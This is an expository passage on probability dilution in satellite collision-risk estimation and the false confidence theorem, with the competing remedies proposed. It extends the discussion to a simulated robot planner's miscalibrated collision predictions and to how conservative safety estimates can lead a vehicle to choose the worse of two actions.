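When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, operators estimate the probability that they will collide. Tracking data give an estimated distance d at the closest approach, and the error in each direction has a standard deviation σ. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than their combined radius R. When σ is much larger than R, the probability of a collision is approximately

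P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²).

This is the probability density at the point of collision multiplied by the area of a disc of radius R. Raising σ increases the exponential term, because a larger error makes a true distance far below d more likely, but it shrinks the fraction R² / 2σ², because the same total probability now covers a larger area. Once σ exceeds d / √2, the second effect is stronger, and the estimated collision probability falls as σ rises.

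*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studies this effect, which is known in the field as probability dilution. The table shows the formula's results for two satellites with a combined radius of 20 metres. The last column uses a threshold of 0.00044, above which a group at NASA treated an encounter as high risk.

| σ | P if the estimated distance is 200 metres | Highest P that any data could give | Head-on collisions below the threshold |
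|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 2% |
| 141 metres | 0.0037 | 0.010 | 4% |
| 400 metres | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 35% |
| 1,000 metres | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 100% |

An analyst who raises σ from 141 to 1,000 metres to be on the safe side makes the computed collision probability about 19 times smaller. At that σ, the probability of safety is at least 0.9998 whatever the tracking data, even if the satellites are heading straight for each other. Balch and colleagues say that errors of more than ten times the combined radius are normal in practice, and that above about 34 times, analysts using the NASA threshold can't detect any collision.

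Part of the reason is that measurement error tends to make close objects look further apart. *Space Oddity?* (Elkantassi and Davison, 2021) shows that the measured squared distance is, on average, the true squared distance plus the error variances in the two directions. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 metres in each direction, the estimated distance for a head-on collision is typically over a kilometre, although the true distance is zero.

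### Whether a diluted probability is wrong

A low probability from poor data can still be calibrated. Suppose the true positions of passing objects are spread evenly over a region many kilometres wide. Among encounters with an estimated distance of 200 metres and a genuine σ of 1,000 metres, about one in 5,000 will end in a collision, as the formula predicts. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) compares this to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are in the car park, they are probably not next to each other, but we have no evidence that they are far apart.

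Balch and colleagues are instead concerned with how often a real collision gets a low estimate of danger. The two frequencies can differ greatly, as they did for the alarms in the previous section. When σ is 1,000 metres, the estimate can be accurate across all encounters taken together and still give no warning of any collision.

Dilution causes two problems. If σ is 1,000 metres, the low estimate may be accurate, but it shouldn't reassure anyone, because better data could change it completely. If σ is really 141 metres and the analyst inflates it as a precaution, the estimate is too low. An analyst who knows only that σ is between 100 and 1,000 metres can avoid the second problem by reporting the highest probability in that range, 0.0037, rather than the probability at either end. Other researchers have proposed using this maximum in place of diluted probabilities. Balch and colleagues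 doubt that this is reliable but say they haven't ruled it out.

Even with the correct σ, calibration depends on the assumption that positions are spread evenly. Elkantassi and Davison object that this assumption, taken literally, puts the other satellite infinitely far away before any data arrive. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding up the probabilities of many encounters may not give the true long-run number of collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

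Balch and colleagues show, in their false confidence theorem, that the problem extends beyond satellites to any method that describes an unknown quantity by an ordinary probability density. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is a false claim to which the method will almost always assign a high probability. To prove this, they consider the claim that the quantity lies outside a tiny region around its true value. The claim is false, but the method gives it a high probability because the region is so small that it gets almost none.

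We can learn little from this alone about the claims people care about, since nobody would test a claim made up to fail. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) finds that, roughly, the vulnerable claims are those that place a quantity outside a convex region (one without dents or holes). "The satellites will not collide" is such a claim, because it places one satellite outside a small disc around the other.

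### Manoeuvring whenever a collision is possible

Balch and colleagues propose that operators draw a region around each satellite that contains its true position with high confidence, and act whenever two regions come closer together than the satellites' combined radius. A region that extends four standard deviations in each direction contains its satellite with about 99.9% confidence. Operators would then fail to detect an impending collision at most 0.227% of the time. Larger errors make the regions larger, so poor data lead to more warnings instead of fewer.

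The drawback of the overlap rule is the number of warnings it gives. If σ is 1,000 metres and both satellites contribute equally to it, each region has a radius of about 2.8 kilometres, and the operator has to act on every encounter with an estimated distance below about 5.7 kilometres. A probability threshold of 1 in 10,000, which Hejduk and colleagues describe as typical, flags encounters below about 1.2 kilometres. If encounters are spread evenly, the overlap rule gives about 23 times as many warnings. The operator does not always have to respond by moving the satellite. Balch and colleagues recommend first collecting more tracking data, which shrinks the regions, if there is time.

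Hejduk and colleagues, who work on collision risk for NASA, argue that poor data should not trigger a manoeuvre. During a manoeuvre, a thruster can stick or another part can fail, and the satellite collects no scientific data until it returns to its normal orbit. They would move a satellite only if good data show that it is in danger, and they conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, add that many proposed alternatives are worked out only in theory and don't address the practical problems.

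Which side is right depends on the risk of manoeuvring, which also has to be estimated. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling the satellite and the collision probability really is 0.0002. Moving is worthwhile only if a collision is more than five times as bad as losing the satellite. It might well be, since the debris can destroy other satellites, but neither the overlap rule nor a fixed probability threshold includes that comparison.

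### A measure that rises with uncertainty

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, reply that operators can avoid dilution by assuming the true distance is exactly R and calculating the probability that the data would then give an estimate at least as large as the observed one. For the satellites above, with an estimated distance of 200 metres, this probability is 0.14 when σ is 100 metres and 0.98 when σ is 1,000 metres. It rises with σ because poor data can't rule out a collision.

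In a simulation, two satellites were barely on a collision course. As the data got noisier, the ordinary method assigned more and more confidence to a miss. The new calculation assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of the simulated datasets, however noisy they were.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) object in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that the method is reliable only for one-sided claims, such as that the distance is below some value. In their example, the true distance is 2, but the method tends to give high confidence to the false claim that it is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They concede that satellite operators need only the one-sided claim, so the objection has little force for collision avoidance. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the false confidence theorem doesn't apply to this method, because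 the method gives a positive probability to a distance of exactly zero and the theorem assumes that no single value has positive probability.

That lump is a good reason not to treat the new figure as a probability. With σ at 1,000 metres, the lump is about 98%, which read as a probability would mean that the satellites were almost certain to meet exactly centre to centre. A figure of 0.98 means that the data are compatible with a collision, not that one is likely. An operator can use it to limit missed collisions but can't weigh it against the risk of a manoeuvre.

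### A robot in a crowded corridor

Dilution can also affect robots that plan paths around people. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, May 2026) compared a simulated wheeled robot's predicted collision risk with how often it came too close to someone. The robot had to travel 36 metres along a corridor while pedestrians walked past and across its path. The tests covered three levels of crowding, with at least 100 runs for each configuration.

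Twenty times a second, the planner generates 400 possible movements for the next two seconds. It computes each movement's collision probability from two uncertainties, one about the robot's position and one about where the pedestrians will go. It then averages the movements, giving safer ones more weight, and the robot carries out the first step of the result. Serfling and colleagues deliberately made each uncertainty too small or too large. The table shows the results for the most crowded corridor. A "collision" is a time step in which the robot was within 0.8 metres of a person.

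| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted collisions | Observed collisions | Travel time | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.82% | 47.3 s | 87.7% |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.31% | 46.7 s | 47.3% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.06% | 56.9 s | 95.4% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.83% | 47.1 s | 67.3% |

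When the planner's model understated the uncertainty about where pedestrians would go, collisions were more than 50 times as common as predicted. Overstating that uncertainty narrowed the gap, but the observed collision rate was higher than the predicted one in all 12 combinations of crowding and uncertainty, so even the most cautious inputs didn't produce a conservative estimate of risk. The true gap may be larger, because the collision averages include only runs in which the robot reached its goal.

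The robot hesitated when its uncertainty about pedestrians was large and its uncertainty about its own position was small. Serfling and colleagues connect this to the "freezing robot" problem, in which the places where people might go fill all the available space, so no path looks safe and the robot stops. Here the robot mostly slowed down, and it still reached its goal in at least 95% of runs. At the middle level of crowding, its average travel time was 62.6 seconds, compared with 46.4 seconds when both uncertainties were too small.

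The slower robot had a lower collision rate in the two busier corridors, but it spent longer among the pedestrians. Multiplying the rate by the travel time gives about 2.3 seconds too close to someone per trip in the busiest corridor, the same as for the robot with both uncertainties too small. In the quietest corridor, the slower robot had the highest collision rate of the four. It also disturbed people more at every level of crowding, as measured by how strongly pedestrians had to react to it. Its high success rate is an advantage, but its caution did not reduce the time it spent too close to people.

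### When both uncertainties are too large

The robot with both uncertainties too large moved faster than the hesitant robot, at 0.80 rather than 0.72 metres per second, and its success rate was 67.3% rather than 95.4%. Its predicted risk was half as high, although its observed collision rate was higher.

Serfling and colleagues attribute this to dilution, and a simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose the robot is about to move exactly where it expects a person to be, and a collision means coming within 0.8 metres. Increasing the combined uncertainty lowers the estimated collision probability, from 86% at a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in each direction to 39% at 0.8 metres and 12% at 1.6 metres.

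The fall in predicted risk is good evidence of dilution, but the fall in success may have another cause. The researchers increased the robot's position uncertainty by changing the settings of the program that estimates its position, which may also have made the estimates worse. The same change also cut the success rate from 87.7% to 47.3% when uncertainty about the pedestrians was too small. A cleaner test would keep the position estimates the same and increase only the uncertainty passed to the planner.

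The effect of the planner's limit on collision probability is also unclear. One formula in the paper sets the limit at 5% and another at 95%. If the planner used 95%, it would rarely have rejected a movement, and its choices must have depended mostly on the weighting of safer movements.

### Choosing between two actions

A conservative estimate can make a system choose a more dangerous fallback, as in the earlier example of a car stopping in a tunnel. Suppose the probability of staying safe is 0.99 if the car continues and 0.97 if it pulls over. If the monitor estimates 0.95 for continuing and 0.97 for pulling over, the car pulls over even though continuing is safer.

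Let a be the true probability of safety for the better action and b for the other, and suppose the monitor underestimates them by m and k. It picks the wrong action if a − m is less than b − k, which is the same as

m − k > a − b.

In the example, the margins differ by 0.04, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the original estimates. The size of each margin therefore matters less than the difference between them. If both estimates are lowered by 0.04, they become 0.95 and 0.93, and the car correctly continues. Margins can differ because the engineer has more data about one action, as with the two roads earlier, or because she applies a cautious method to the main controller but assumes the fallback is safe.

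Conservative estimates still limit the loss. The chosen action is at least as safe as its estimate, which is at least as high as the estimate for the rejected action. In the example, the car is guaranteed a 0.97 chance of safety, and its true chance is also 0.97. It gives up a further 0.02 by rejecting the better action. That loss can never exceed the margin on the better action, which here is 0.04.

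Accurate estimates for both actions avoid most of this loss. If each is within 0.005 of the truth, the estimate is at least 0.985 for continuing and at most 0.975 for pulling over, so the car always continues. The car can choose wrongly only when the true probabilities are within 0.01 of each other, so a wrong choice lowers the probability of safety by at most 0.01.

To compare two actions, a car needs estimates that are calibrated jointly, for each pair of values. Among all cases in which the monitor outputs 0.95 for continuing and 0.97 for pulling over, continuing has to be safe 95% of the time and pulling over 97% of the time. Always choosing the action with the higher estimate is then the safest rule that uses only those two numbers. Calibrating each estimate separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose pulling over is safe 97% of the time on average but only 90% of the time in fog, and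 the monitor outputs 0.95 for continuing mainly in fog. A car that compares that 0.95 with the average of 0.97 will then pull over mainly in fog, when pulling over is most dangerous.

As with the alarms in the previous section, engineers see only the result of the action the car took. So they can best check these pairs of estimates in a simulator, by running the same situation once with each action.
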